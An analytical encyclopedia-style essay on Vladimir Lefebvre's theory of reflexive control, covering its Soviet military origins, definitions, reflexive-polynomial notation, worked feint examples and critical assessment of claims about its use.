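# Vladimir Lefebvre's theory of reflexive control

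## Where the idea came from and what it means

Reflexive control is a way of steering another party's decision by supplying the grounds for it. The controller first picks the decision, then works out what the other side would have to believe or want to reach it on its own. Vladimir Lefebvre (1936–2020), a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, proposed the idea in the 1960s while working on computer aids for military decisions. Soviet officers took it up, and American analysts began writing about it in the 1980s. The term is now common in Western commentary on Russian propaganda, where it is often used more broadly than Lefebvre intended, to mean little more than clever manipulation.

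Lefebvre, a native of Leningrad, lived through the German siege of the city as a child. Семенов (2017) writes in *Полифоническая персонология В.А. Лефевра и фундаментальное развитие рефлексивных наук о человеке* that he finished a correspondence degree in physics and mathematics at Moscow State University in 1963 while working. He worked in military cybernetics, the study of control and communication applied to armed forces, and belonged to the Moscow Methodological Circle, a group of philosophers and logicians around Georgy Shchedrovitsky. According to Семенов, the first research on reflexion, Lefebvre's word for forming a picture of one's own or another's thinking, began where his work in cybernetics met his work with the Circle. In 1974 he emigrated to the United States, where he later worked at the University of California, Irvine. He made his name there with *Algebra of Conscience* (1982),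 a book about ethics. Umpleby's *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition* summarizes its thesis as the claim that the dominant ethical systems of the West and the Soviet Union differed fundamentally.

### The problem of 1963

In the early 1960s Lefebvre worked at the First Computer Center of the Soviet Ministry of Defense, which was looking for ways to optimise decisions. He worked under a Colonel Tkachenko in a unit that developed algorithms for automation. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), a study for the US military, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Lefebvre's colleagues were using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome also depends on what somebody else chooses. They judged decisions by the guaranteed result, which is the best outcome a side can secure whatever the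 opponent does.

In a made-up case that illustrates the standard, a commander can attack through a northern or a southern pass, and the defender can place its only reserve division at either. The numbers measure the ground the attacker gains.

| | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 2 | 9 |
| Attack in the south | 6 | 4 |

The worst outcome of a northern attack is 2 and the worst outcome of a southern attack is 4, so a cautious commander goes south and can count on at least 4. (Choosing at random, with a two in nine chance of going north, raises the guaranteed average to about 5.1.) The great merit of this calculation is that it requires no guess about what the defender thinks, since such guesses are often wrong.

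In 1963 Lefebvre proposed a different kind of system, with three units. One would simulate the commander's own decisions, another would simulate the adversary's, and the third would make the decision. His critics objected that a decision must secure the guaranteed result and must not depend on what the adversary decides. The objection is serious because an attacker who goes north when a simulation puts the reserve in the south will gain 9 if the simulation is right but 2 if it is wrong, which is less than the cautious commander could have guaranteed.

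Lefebvre answered with reflexive control. He argued that the adversary also bases his decisions on information about the field of conflict, both sides' troops and their fighting ability. A side that can influence this information can bring about the decision it wants instead of only predicting it. The adversary then makes a choice that looks optimal to him but is in fact optimal for the other side. In the example, a defender convinced that the attack is coming in the south will put the reserve there, because 4 is a smaller loss than 6. The attacker then goes north and gains 9. Reflexive control does not remove the risk the critics raised, though, because a defender who sees through the scheme will leave the reserve in the north.

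Lefebvre told the story a little differently half a century later, in an interview for SOFREP's *Russian reflexive control is subverting the American political landscape*. He recalled reading classified works on tactics and strategy and finding only the concept of disinformation, which he thought "too narrow". He cared about control over the enemy's decision-making, which he said had to begin with building a model of the enemy. The two versions are broadly consistent, since the second of his three units is such a model. However, they are probably not independent, because Chotikul questioned Lefebvre for her study.

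### Two definitions

The older definition, from the 1960s, is that reflexive control is the process of "transferring grounds for making decisions from one opponent to the other", in Chotikul's English version. Lefebvre's co-author Georgy Smolyan gives the same definition in Russian in a birthday tribute, *В.А. Лефевру — 80* (Смолян, 2016), and dates its first statement to the mid-1960s. The American military analyst Timothy Thomas also credits it to Lefebvre, in a slightly different translation.

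The later definition is Lefebvre's in substance, but some writers credit it to Thomas (2004). In February 1984 Lefebvre wrote a report on reflexive control for Science Applications, an American contractor. On its fourth page, according to Chotikul's citation, he described the method as passing to another party, friend or enemy, "specially prepared information to incline him to voluntarily make the predetermined decision". Twenty years later, Thomas's *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* opened with the same wording, gave no source for it, and added "desired by the initiator of the action" at the end. Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela credited the definition to Thomas in 2020. *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad* (Saíz Lasheras, 2025), which quotes them to attack their argument, also calls it Thomas's description. A writer who includes the added words took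 the definition from Thomas, directly or indirectly.

The 1960s definition mentions only opponents, while the 1984 definition allows the other party to be a partner. The newer definition also replaces "grounds" with "information", which is less precise because a goal or a decision rule can be a ground without being information in any ordinary sense. It also makes explicit that the decision is predetermined and voluntary. Neither definition requires the information to be false, and the sentence before the 1984 definition, which SOFREP quotes, expressly allows true information.

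Together, the definitions describe an arrangement with five parts. The first is a controller, here the attacker at the two passes. The second is the controller's model of the other side, which is that this defender sends reserves wherever an attack seems to be coming. The third is the grounds the controller supplies, which may be a picture of the situation (tents and radio traffic near the southern pass), a goal, or a doctrine, meaning the rule by which a side turns its goal and its picture into a decision. The fourth is the defender's decision, made alone from those grounds, to order the reserve south. The fifth is the desired result, which the attacker had chosen before setting up the tents and which is that same order.

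### What counts as reflexive control

Reflexive control works through the opponent's reasoning, so plain force does not count. An attacker who blows up the only road north keeps the defender's reserve out of the north by removing an option, without influencing the defender's reasoning. The passage that contains the older definition distinguishes reflexive control from "blatant force". A feint by a real division does count, whatever damage it does, because of what the enemy concludes from it. In one of his own examples, quoted by SOFREP, Lefebvre pointed out that the informational action was a real manoeuvre on the battlefield, with no forged papers or staged radio exchange.

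Open threats are harder to classify. "Leave the city by noon or we shell it" gives the other side grounds for a decision, and the other side works out that decision for itself, though the threatener chose it in advance. The 1960s wording alone gives no clear reason to exclude this. The 1984 wording excludes it, at least if "voluntarily" has any force, because compliance under threat is the standard example of an involuntary choice. Thomas adds that the controller keeps the desired decision strictly secret, and a threatener who wants what the ultimatum demands has announced it. But an ultimatum with a hidden purpose, such as making the enemy rush reserves to the city and strip another front of troops, is a textbook case of reflexive control.

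Military writers have defined reflexive control much more loosely. Major General M. D. Ionov, whose articles Thomas summarises, listed four methods for passing information to an enemy in order to control him. The first was "power pressure", which included ultimatums, threats of sanctions and even limited strikes to put forces out of action. Some of these can serve as messages, but a strike that only destroys a battery does not control anyone's reasoning. Counting it as reflexive control stretches Lefebvre's definition to cover most of warfare.

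Honest persuasion can be hard to distinguish from reflexive control. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to accept an operation, knows that the patient fears pain more than death, and therefore talks only about how painless the procedure is. Everything she says may be true, but this is reflexive control, because she has a model of the patient, has picked the decision, and has selected her reasons for their effect. A doctor who presents the figures she herself finds relevant, and would accept a refusal, is not exercising reflexive control, because she has not fixed the result in advance. The distinction depends on whether the speaker chooses reasons because they are good or because they will work on this listener. Lefebvre's definitions don't mention honesty, so this is an interpretation of "specially prepared" and "predetermined", but without some such interpretation every successful argument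 would count as reflexive control.

Most bargaining is not reflexive control. A buyer who offers more money openly changes the seller's real situation, and they usually reach a price that neither had settled beforehand. But a buyer who leaves a rival's brochure on the table so that the seller will panic and cut the price is using reflexive control.

Lying is neither necessary nor sufficient for reflexive control. Somebody who exaggerates the size of an army out of vanity, or floods the enemy with false reports hoping something useful will follow, is not aiming at a particular decision. The same exaggeration counts as reflexive control once the liar has reasoned that this enemy, with this doctrine, will respond by retreating. The older texts use the term more loosely than their own definition allows. The passage in Chotikul goes on to class provocation, intrigue, disguise and "deceit in general"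 as achievements of reflexive control. Chotikul also describes a "destructive" variety that paralyses the enemy's decision-making. An enemy who can no longer decide has not made the predetermined decision, so this variety fits neither definition.

Lefebvre's "voluntarily" has to mean uncoerced, which is much weaker than informed. Nobody forced the defender to move the reserve south. He applied his own rule to his own aims and would have said the order was his, but he would have decided otherwise had he known where the tents came from. A court would hesitate to call a contract voluntary if one party had obtained the other's signature that way. The passage with the older definition is more explicit, describing control as "a forcing of a certain behavioral strategy" on the opponent, carried out through his own logic. The gap between uncoerced and informed choice is narrower when the controller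 sends only true information. Implanting a goal widens it, because then even the standard by which the victim would judge the outcome comes from somebody else.

### Why "reflexive"

"Reflexive" here comes from the philosophical term for thought that turns back on itself, not from "reflex". Семенов traces the term through Descartes, Locke and Hegel. In an interview with Петровский (2013), in *Космизм рефлексии Лефевра*, Lefebvre said that his models of the mind began as drawings of little men. The first is the person. Inside his head is a second, his unconscious image of himself, and inside the second's head is a third, the image he is conscious of. In a conflict, the heads also contain images of the other side, including the other side's image of the person. Reflexive control works by altering one of these images.

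A reflex is nearly the opposite of reflexion, since it is a fixed response that bypasses thought, but examples of the two being confused are easy to find. Thomas writes of a "reflex" that consists in imitating the enemy's reasoning, and of a side having a higher "degree of reflex". Lefebvre's term is rank of reflexion, the number of layers of "he thinks that I think" that a side takes into account. Elsewhere, in a passage that SOFREP reproduces, Thomas explains the parading of fake Soviet missiles before foreign attachés by saying that the Soviets understood their opponent's reflexes. A reader could easily conclude that reflexive control means triggering an automatic response. But the attachés observed, drew conclusions and wrote detailed reports, and the deception depended on their doing this conscientiously.

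### From 1963 to 1984

The dates below come from Chotikul for the military side and from Смолян and Семенов for Lefebvre's books and career.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Lefebvre proposes the three-unit system |
| 1964 | He introduces indices for each side's goal, doctrine, map and decision, a step towards his algebraic notation |
| 1967 | *Conflicting Structures*, his first book |
| 1968 | *Algebra of Conflict*, with Smolyan |
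| 1971 | He defends a dissertation on reflexion in engineering psychology |
| 1974 | He emigrates to the United States |
| 1976 | V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, senior Soviet staff officers, discuss reflexive control in *Problems of Military Systems Engineering* |
| 1977 | *The Structure of Awareness*, in English |
| 1982 | *Algebra of Conscience* |
| 1984 | The report for Science Applications, with the second definition |

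The table omits one episode because its date and details are uncertain. Lefebvre maintained that the Soviet authorities classified the subject after a secret report on it reached the KGB. Chotikul, citing him, dates the report to 1968 in her text, but a chart in the same study appears to give 1969. She calls the report's author, Panov, a KGB agent. In the later interview, Lefebvre described Panov as a scientist and colleague who had founded an institute to search foreign journals, and who wanted the work classified over Lefebvre's objections. In his account, the KGB looked for an American equivalent, found none, and set up a laboratory. He said he gave its scientists a seminar and then refused an invitation to work for the KGB. Chotikul had heard of the laboratory only as a rumour.

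Both sources rely on Lefebvre's word for the claim of secrecy, and the timing is doubtful. Chotikul's introduction, written in 1986, puts the top secret classification "within the past few years", long after Panov's report. Work on reflexive control also continued to be published openly. *Conflicting Structures* had a second edition in 1973, a Soviet encyclopedia of cybernetics carried an entry on reflexive control in 1974, and Druzhinin and Kontorov's book appeared in 1976. The KGB may well have classified particular military applications, but it did not make the idea itself secret.

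## Lefebvre's notation for nested pictures of a conflict

Sentences about what one side thinks the other side thinks become hard to follow after two or three layers. Lefebvre replaced them with an algebra in which each layer is one letter. In *The structure of awareness* (1977), the English version of *Conflicting Structures*, he presented the notation as a step toward "a symbolic language of human reflexion".

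### Building a polynomial

T stands for the real situation, and X and Y for the two sides. Tx is X's picture of the situation and Ty is Y's. Either picture may be wrong. Txy is Y's picture of X's picture, so the last letter always names the side that holds the outermost picture.

Suppose a bridge has collapsed. X does not know this and is marching towards it. Y's scouts know about the bridge and have watched X's columns, so Y also knows that X is mistaken.

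| Term | Meaning | Content |
|---|---|---|
| T | the real situation | the bridge is down |
| Tx | X's picture | the bridge is standing |
| Ty | Y's picture | the bridge is down |
| Txy | Y's picture of X's picture | X thinks the bridge is standing |

The order of the letters matters. Tyx is X's picture of Y's picture. If X thinks about Y's picture, he probably assumes that Y also believes the bridge is standing.

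A reflexive polynomial is the sum of such terms, here T + Tx + Ty + Txy. The plus signs only join the terms into a list. Chotikul gives the general form as T + Qx + Py, where Q is best read as everything in X's view of the conflict and P as everything in Y's. At the bridge, Q is T because X considers only the terrain, and P is T + Tx because Y considers the terrain and X's view of it.

Each act of reflexion adds a layer, and multiplication shows how. Start with T alone. When X forms a picture of the situation, multiply by (1 + x), which gives T + Tx. The 1 keeps what was already there and the x adds X's picture of it. When Y then forms a picture of everything so far, including X's picture, multiply by (1 + y):

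(T + Tx)(1 + y) = T + Tx + Ty + Txy

This is the bridge polynomial. If X then reflects on all of that, multiplying by (1 + x) again adds Txx, Tyx and Txyx. It also produces a second Tx, which is listed only once. Txx is X's picture of his own picture, which he needs in order to ask whether he might be wrong. Txyx is X's picture of what Y thinks X believes, without which X cannot wonder whether Y has noticed his mistake.

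Standard game theory usually avoids these layers by assuming common knowledge, which means that everybody knows the facts of the game, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on without end. *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2014), a survey of the later mathematics, describes common knowledge as the special case in which beliefs of all orders coincide. Lefebvre's notation is useful when beliefs differ, because under common knowledge Tx, Ty, Txy and every longer term would have the same content and nobody would need to write them out.

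The survey credits Lefebvre with introducing the term "reflexive games" in 1965, but finds that his publications on them discussed the effects of reflexion qualitatively and offered no general concept of a solution. They gave no general rule for working out what each side will do from what each side believes. The bridge polynomial, for example, shows that Y knows more than X, but not whether Y will ambush the columns, block their retreat or simply let them waste a day.

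### Goals, doctrines and decisions

Lefebvre indexed the other parts of a decision in the same way, to get from beliefs to an action. G stands for a goal, D for a doctrine and R for a decision (the letters are English stand-ins for his Russian ones). Gy is Y's goal, and Gyx is the goal that X attributes to Y. Dy is the doctrine, or rule, that Y follows, and Dyx is the one X thinks Y follows.

Y derives his decision, Ry, from Ty, Gy and Dy. X tries to predict it by running the same derivation on his own versions, Tyx, Gyx and Dyx, and arrives at Ryx. If all three versions are accurate, so is the prediction. If X knows exactly what Y has seen but thinks Y wants to destroy X's army, when Y only wants to delay it, X will prepare for an ambush that Y isn't planning.

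Lefebvre's notation shows which beliefs and aims go into a decision, but the derivation remains informal. Someone still has to know the doctrine well enough to apply it.

### Rank of reflexion

The rank of reflexion is the number of these layers. If X has rank zero, his view contains only Tx. At rank one it also contains Tyx, and at rank two it also contains Txyx. If we leave aside thoughts about oneself, the rank is one less than the number of letters after T in the longest term that ends in x.

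When Chotikul questioned him in the 1980s, Lefebvre gave American society as a whole a rank of zero. He believed that Americans considered only the situation as they perceived it and ignored how it looked to the opponent. He gave Soviet society a rank of one and said that deliberate education was quickly raising that rank. Chotikul reports no measurements to support either rank, and she notes the Soviet view that individuals within a society differ. The ratings are best treated as the opinion of an émigré who wanted to alert his new country.

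Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military writer whose scheme Thomas summarises, defined the degrees by behaviour:

- Degree 0: side A acts independently of what side B does.
- Degree 1: A models B's behaviour, on the assumption that B takes no account of A.
- Degree 2: B has degree 1, and A allows for this.

The two scales do not quite match. A commander who tracks the enemy's troops and predicts their next move, but never asks how things look to the enemy, has rank zero by Lefebvre's description of the Americans and degree one by Leonenko's definition. A distinction made by Novikov and Chkhartishvili explains the difference. The terms in T record what they call informational reflexion, which is thinking about the facts and about what others know of them. Leonenko's degrees count strategic reflexion, which is thinking about how others make decisions.

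Chotikul and Thomas both report the claim that the side with the higher rank has the advantage. This can hold only if that side also judges its opponent's rank correctly. Otherwise, it could expect a subtle plan from a simple opponent and guard against the wrong thing.

### Control as a replacement

Reflexive control now has a compact form:

Tyx → Ty

The left side is what X wants Y to believe, and the right side is what Y believes. The arrow stands for whatever X does to make Y believe it. Awkwardly, Tyx has two meanings. In a description of the conflict it is what X thinks Y believes, but in a formula for control it is what X intends Y to believe. The two coincide only once X thinks he has succeeded.

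The form also works when one act of control contains another. *Методологический и философский анализ развития проблематики управления* (Лепский, 2019) applies it to a published anecdote about intelligence work in Halle, Germany. An officer wants his agent, Kluge, to befriend Otto, a vain music lover with useful contacts in the West. Otto dines at a wine bar every Friday with a lady friend. Kluge is to start an argument about music with the bar's pianist and make small mistakes on purpose, so that Otto will correct him to impress his companion.

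Lepsky, who calls Lefebvre his teacher, writes the first step as (…)ok → (…)o, where o is Otto and k is Kluge. The brackets contain the situation and the pictures that the pianist, Kluge and Otto have of it. What Kluge wants Otto to think becomes what Otto thinks. The last step is ((…)d)o → (…)d, where d is the lady. Otto is now the controller, and what he wants her to think becomes what she thinks. Kluge controls Otto by giving him a chance to control somebody else. The purpose of the plan was for Otto to make the approach himself, and he does.

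### The ten kinds of transfer

Chotikul takes from Lefebvre a list of ten ways to carry out reflexive control. She refers readers to his work for the details and gives no examples, so the examples below that have no source are illustrations.

The simplest method is for X to give Y false information about the situation, written Tyx → Ty. For example, X sets up wooden tanks in a forest, and Y's pilots report an armoured division there.

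X can also create a goal for the opponent, Gyx → Gy. Лепский finds an example in the same story from Halle. The officer learned that the wine bar would probably be full that evening, which would have ruined the plan. He told the head waiter, Rolf, that a world congress of redheads had just ended in Stockholm, that this was International Redheads' Day, and that influential local redheads might come to celebrate. Rolf put "reserved" signs on the tables and let in only redheads. Лепский classes this as giving Rolf a goal, but the categories are harder to separate in practice than in theory, and this could equally be classed as giving him false information about the situation. The officer supplied only invented facts, and Rolf, who already wanted to please important guests, worked out the rest himself.

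To create a doctrine, Dyx → Dy, X has to change the rule by which Y draws conclusions. If X shells Y's trenches before each of six attacks, Y will learn to expect an attack after shelling and to relax without it. X then makes the seventh attack without shelling. This takes longer than planting a false report, and Y may abandon the rule after a single surprise. Chotikul judges that an enemy's goals and his picture of the situation are the easiest to influence, and that the rest of his decision process may be harder.

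Transferring a decision, Ryx → Ry, means giving the opponent the conclusion itself. For example, an officer on Y's staff who secretly works for X might propose the retreat that X wants. This fits Lefebvre's definition of reflexive control only loosely, because he defined it as transferring the grounds for a decision. It fits better if Y examines the proposal and finds his own reasons for it.

The next five kinds use longer terms. Chotikul calls one "transferring an image of the stage", meaning the situation, and gives three others only as transformations and the last as a chain. On the most natural reading, in all five X tries to change what Y thinks about X's thinking. For instance, X lets Y capture a map that doesn't show Y's minefield. Y already knows where the mines are, so his picture of the ground does not change, but he now believes that X will walk into them. Doctrines can be used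 in a similar way. Ionov, whose methods Thomas lists, recommended publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine, which would mislead the enemy about the rules his opponent follows.

These schemes can go a layer deeper. Suppose Y sets up dummy guns and X recognises them as dummies. X shells them for a morning anyway, so that Y will think the trick has worked and keep relying on it. Лепский calls this double reflexive control, in which one side uncovers the other's scheme and then sends back evidence that the scheme succeeded. According to Chotikul, the more complicated chains become available as the rank of reflexion rises. In the notation, this is because X cannot plan a change in Txy unless his own view contains a term for it, Txyx.

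The last kind is the neutralisation of the opponent's deductions. X prevents Y from working out what X will do, for example by varying his methods or leaving the choice to chance. Лепский reports an experiment that may show how this works. In conflict games, a player who had beaten every other participant one on one lost when he faced two weaker players together. Лепский argues that the stronger player could not model the pair because he could not tell which of them was making the decisions. The two may also have won because they reasoned better together than either did alone. Neutralisation, like the "destructive" variety of reflexive control, does not lead the opponent to any particular decision.

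Druzhinin and Kontorov used a shorter list, which Chotikul also gives: camouflage, disinformation, demonstration (showing readiness to begin an action) and stimulation. They organised it mostly by technique, whereas Lefebvre organised his mainly by which part of the opponent's thinking changes. Their list is less tidy because they define stimulation as conveying information that causes the adversary to act in a predetermined way, which describes reflexive control as a whole.

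### A feint at two passes

In this invented example, X must attack through a northern or a southern pass, and Y can guard only one. The attack succeeds with probability 0.2 at the guarded pass and 0.9 at the other.

If X tosses a coin to choose the pass, his chance of success is the average of 0.2 and 0.9, or 0.55, whichever pass Y guards. If Y tosses a coin too, no choice of pass gives X a better chance than 0.55, so 0.55 is X's guaranteed result.

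Now suppose that X tries a feint. He puts tents and radio traffic in the north, keeps his main force in the south and attacks there. His plan is Tyx → Ty, with "the main force is in the north" as the picture he wants Y to hold. The terms then look like this:

| Term | Y falls for the feint | Y sees through it |
|---|---|---|
| T, where the main force is | south | south |
| Tx, X's picture | south | south |
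| Ty, Y's picture | north | south |
| Tyx, what X thinks Y believes | north | north |
| Tyxy, Y's picture of what X thinks Y believes | absent | north |
| Pass that Y guards | north | south |
| X's chance of success | 0.9 | 0.2 |

X's own view is the same in both columns, so he cannot tell from it which column applies. The feint works if and only if Ty matches Tyx. A Y who falls for it considers only the situation as he perceives it, which gives him rank zero on Lefebvre's scale. X has rank one, and a Y who sees through the feint and understands what X expects of him has rank two.

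Let q be the probability that Y falls for the feint, and suppose for now that he otherwise sees through it. X's chance of success is

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

This is greater than 0.55 only if q is greater than one half. At q = 0.7 the feint gives X a chance of 0.69, well above his chance with the coin. At q = 0.3 his chance is only 0.41, and he would do better without the feint. The polynomial does not supply q, so X has to estimate it from what he knows about Y. Lefebvre's critics in 1963 wanted to avoid this kind of guess.

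The break-even point of one half depends on the assumption that Y either falls for the feint or sees through it. He may also ignore the tents and toss a coin, in which case X's chance is 0.55 again. If s is the probability that Y sees through the feint, and he tosses a coin whenever he neither falls for it nor sees through it, X's chance becomes

0.55 + 0.35(q − s)

The feint now helps X whenever Y is more likely to fall for it than to see through it. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, X's chance is 0.62, even though the feint usually has no effect.

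Y can protect himself by always tossing a coin, because then no arrangement of tents can raise X's chance above 0.55. If X suspects that Y has learned his habits, he can use a coin too, pitching the tents in the north and then tossing to decide where to attack. Y can then deduce nothing from the tents, but X's chance returns to the guaranteed 0.55.

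## Truth, deception and the conditions for success

Lefebvre and Smolyan wrote in *Algebra of Conflict* (1968), as quoted by Chotikul, that "in contrast to a scholarly debate, the most inventive liar wins in conflict". The book also counts provocation, intrigue and disguise as reflexive control. In 1984, however, Lefebvre wrote that to predetermine the decision of an adversary, or even an ally, "sometimes it is necessary to send him true information". The two statements are compatible because the controller chooses a message for the decision it will produce, and whether the message is true matters only if that affects the decision.

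Suppose a general in a besieged town wants his ally to march to his relief tonight. The ally would prefer to wait a week for his heavy guns, but the general knows that his ally never passes up a battle he expects to win. This afternoon the besiegers sent away two of their five brigades. The general reports this but does not mention that the town has food for another month. His report is true, and it makes the ally's picture of the situation more accurate. The ally orders the march, though he would have waited if he had known about the food.

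With an enemy, a true message can even produce a false belief. In the earlier example of the two passes, X attacks in the south and succeeds with probability 0.9 if Y guards the north and 0.2 if Y guards the south. Let b be the probability that Y believes what X tells him, and suppose that Y otherwise assumes the opposite. X's chance of success is then

- 0.2 + 0.7b if he falsely announces an attack in the north
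- 0.9 − 0.7b if he truthfully announces an attack in the south

X should therefore lie to a trusting enemy and tell the truth to a suspicious one. At b = 0.3, his chance of success is 0.41 if he lies and 0.69 if he tells the truth.

Military writers have usually stayed closer to plain deception. V. N. Karankevich, a Russian author quoted in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019), recommended sending enemy commanders false information "and under certain conditions, partly true information". *Reflexive Control* (Kamphuis, 2018) describes the theory as a more refined version of maskirovka, the Russian term for military deception.

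### Why the influence has to stay hidden

According to *Algebra of Conflict*, a side has the greatest advantage when it can influence the opponent's picture, goals or doctrine and also conceal that it is doing so. Concealment matters because an opponent who recognises the purpose of a message will draw different conclusions from it. If the ally learns that the general kept quiet about the food, he will wonder what the next report leaves out, even though every report so far has been true. Schumann (2018), in *Reflexive Games in Management*, includes concealment in the definition, in which a player tries to make the opponent's actions transparent while keeping his own obscure.

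In his 1984 report, Lefebvre applied the same idea to Soviet propaganda. He wrote that its main condition for success was "masking the very fact of influence". One of his examples was the remark "You have red tape and we have red tape", which is true and sounds harmless. He thought such remarks encouraged Western audiences to see the two societies as alike and so to trust Soviet speakers.

Some influence works even when the target knows the motive behind it. If the ally can count the besiegers' brigades himself, the general's report remains a good reason to march even when the ally knows why the general sent it. The general only has to hide what he left out. Lefebvre's late example involved hardly any concealment. When SOFREP asked him for a recent case, he chose Vladimir Putin's response to Barack Obama's expulsion of 35 Russian diplomats. Putin expelled nobody and invited the children of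 American diplomats in Moscow to a New Year's party at the Kremlin. Lefebvre called this reflexive control over "mass cognition" and said it presented Putin as the man of peace and Obama as the man of conflict. The invitation was real and its motive was easy to guess. But Lefebvre did not name a decision that Putin wanted his audience to make, so the example does not meet Lefebvre's own definition of reflexive control.

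### Messages, rules and paralysis

Chotikul takes two further distinctions from the 1984 report. The first is between selecting the messages that reach the other side and changing how the other side processes them. The general selects messages when he leaves out any mention of the food. He might change the processing by spending months persuading his ally that one should always attack a divided enemy at once. He would then hardly need to select anything, because an ordinary report of the brigades' departure would start the march.

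The second distinction is between constructive control, which leads the enemy to a chosen decision, and destructive control, which paralyses or wrecks his ability to decide. One destructive method, which Colonel S. A. Komov, a Russian military writer of the 1990s, called "overload", is to send the enemy a mass of conflicting information. The enemy's staff may then spend so long reconciling reports that they don't issue orders in time. Thomas includes overload in his summary of Komov's methods.

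Destructive control needs a less exact model of the enemy, since the controller doesn't have to predict which conclusion the staff would have reached. But he does have to know what the enemy's troops will do without orders. Paralysing the staff may suit him if the reserve stays where it is, but if local commanders have standing instructions to march towards gunfire, it may lead the reserve to attack him. Overload can also spoil constructive control, because a staff with too much to read may miss the forged report meant to send the reserve south.

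### Conditions and limits

Lefebvre supplied only some of the conditions for success that appear in the literature.

| Condition or limit | Who states it |
|---|---|
| The controller needs an accurate image of how the opponent sees the situation and applies his doctrine | Lefebvre, 1968 |
| The opponent must not notice the influence | Lefebvre, 1968 and 1984 |
| The controller must not underestimate the opponent's abilities or rank of reflexion | Chotikul, without a source |
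| The controller must not repeat his techniques | Chotikul, without a source |
| Success is likelier if the controller knows the enemy's original plan | Ionov, 1995 |
| The enemy may discover the scheme and start counter-control | Ionov, 1995 |
| A coalition is a far more complex target than a single state | Ionov, 1995 |
| Computers make a scheme easier to detect | Leonenko, 1995 |

An accurate model of the opponent is the most demanding of these conditions. According to Chotikul, the Soviets believed that the quality of the opponent's reasoning did not matter as long as the controller imitated it closely. Druzhinin and Kontorov wrote that the controller would have to know the enemy's politics, ideology, doctrine, objectives, forces and organisation, as well as his commanders' personal qualities, relationships and emotional state. Chotikul says that players commonly fill gaps in the model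 by assuming that the opponent resembles them in those respects, a practice the game theorist Martin Shubik called external symmetry.

Chotikul warns only against underestimating the opponent's rank. *Recurrent and multi-layer neural networks playing Even-Odd* (2020), a paper on programs that play a guessing game, states that a player must be exactly one rank above the opponent to win, so overestimating the opponent's rank would also prevent a win.

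Her advice against repetition cannot apply to the creation of a doctrine, which depends on repetition, as in the example of the shelled trenches.

Ionov expected exposure to become more common as weapons and especially reconnaissance improved. An enemy who discovers a scheme can pretend to fall for it, which leaves the controller worse off than if he had never tried. In a Russian naval journal in 1999, Captain F. Chausov proposed measuring this risk as the difference between guaranteed effectiveness, the lowest result a fixed plan can give whatever the enemy does, and situational effectiveness, the result the commander expects. Thomas reproduces this measure. For the feint at the two passes, the values are 0.2 and 0.9, a gap of 0.7, while for a coin toss both are 0.55, so there is no gap. The measure shows how much depends on the enemy's reaction but not how likely that reaction is, so it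 cannot replace an estimate of whether the feint clears its break-even point.

Leonenko thought that computers would hinder reflexive control because they process data and calculate options quickly, which helps an opponent recognize a deception. A computer could compare the radio traffic near a pass with fuel deliveries and detect that the supposed division uses no fuel. But he thought computers might sometimes make control easier, since they lack human intuition. A program with fixed rules also gives the same answer to the same data, so an enemy who obtains a copy can rehearse a deception until it works, which he cannot do with a general. Leonenko was writing in 1995, and Thomas added in a 2004 footnote that nobody could say what powers computers might acquire.

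### Control without feedback

Chotikul reports that Soviet experiments showed reflexive control could work without feedback, which most control systems rely on. A thermostat, for example, keeps measuring the temperature of the room it heats. Feedback helps a controller measure the effect and correct mistakes, she writes, but he can omit it "without adverse results" where it would be too difficult or expensive. SOFREP credits Lefebvre with the discovery and adds that a single piece of disinformation is enough for the method to work. Neither gives a source for the finding.

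It is certainly possible to succeed without feedback, since a letter can persuade somebody who never replies. But doing without it usually has a cost, which the two passes can illustrate. Without feedback, X's chance with the feint is 0.2 + 0.7q, where q is again the probability that Y falls for it instead of seeing through it. If reliable scouts tell him which pass Y is guarding, he can always attack the other one and succeed with probability 0.9. The scouts are therefore worth

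0.9 − (0.2 + 0.7q) = 0.7(1 − q)

At q = 0.7, X's loss from doing without feedback is 0.21. The loss is zero only when q is 1, meaning X is certain to deceive Y.

This calculation covers a single battle. Over several battles, a controller who never sees the results also cannot correct his model of the enemy, and he may keep using a feint long after it has stopped working. But feedback can mislead him, because Y can march his reserve north in daylight for the scouts to see and bring it back at night.

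The experiments are difficult to assess. Chotikul writes that they "proved" the efficacy of Lefebvre's ideas, but she cites Lefebvre's own 1984 report and does not describe the tasks, the players, the number of trials or the results. Lepsky does describe a set-up, in which a strong player lost to two weaker ones, but it concerns a way of avoiding control.

A convincing experiment would have to separate control from prediction. Suppose a machine plays a guessing game against people and wins 600 rounds out of 1,000, when chance would give it about 500. It has almost certainly found a pattern in their play, but the pattern may be only that people avoid making the same choice three times running. To test for control, the experimenters could have the machine fix a choice in advance and send signals to a randomly chosen half of the players. If the signals worked, those players would make that choice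 more often than the others did. Without results of this kind, Chotikul's "proved" is evidence only that Lefebvre was satisfied with the experiments.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Control is even harder to demonstrate in historical cases, because nobody can rerun the decision without the message. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Thomas reported in 2004 that some Russians saw it as a classic American use of reflexive control. In their account, the Soviet Union tried to keep pace with what the Americans had achieved, or said they had achieved, and the cost exhausted its economy. According to Thomas, Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at Russia's General Staff Academy, believed that American information weapons did more than any others to defeat the Soviet Union.

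An arms race could have produced the same events without any reflexive control. If the United States simply tried to build a missile shield and the Soviet Union responded, then the Americans changed the real situation, much as a buyer does by raising an offer. Even exaggerated reports of progress would not prove reflexive control, because American officials might have exaggerated to win money from Congress, in which case any effect on Moscow was a by-product.

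American documents written before the Soviet response would be good evidence of control if they named Soviet overspending as the aim and explained why Soviet leaders would choose it. But the Soviets could have overspent for other reasons, so Soviet records would also have to show that the leaders relied on the American claims. Spending would have to rise beyond existing Soviet plans, and by enough to seriously damage the economy. Thomas offers no such evidence. He reports what some Russians believed, and a military instructor might well prefer an explanation of the Soviet collapse that makes his own subject important.

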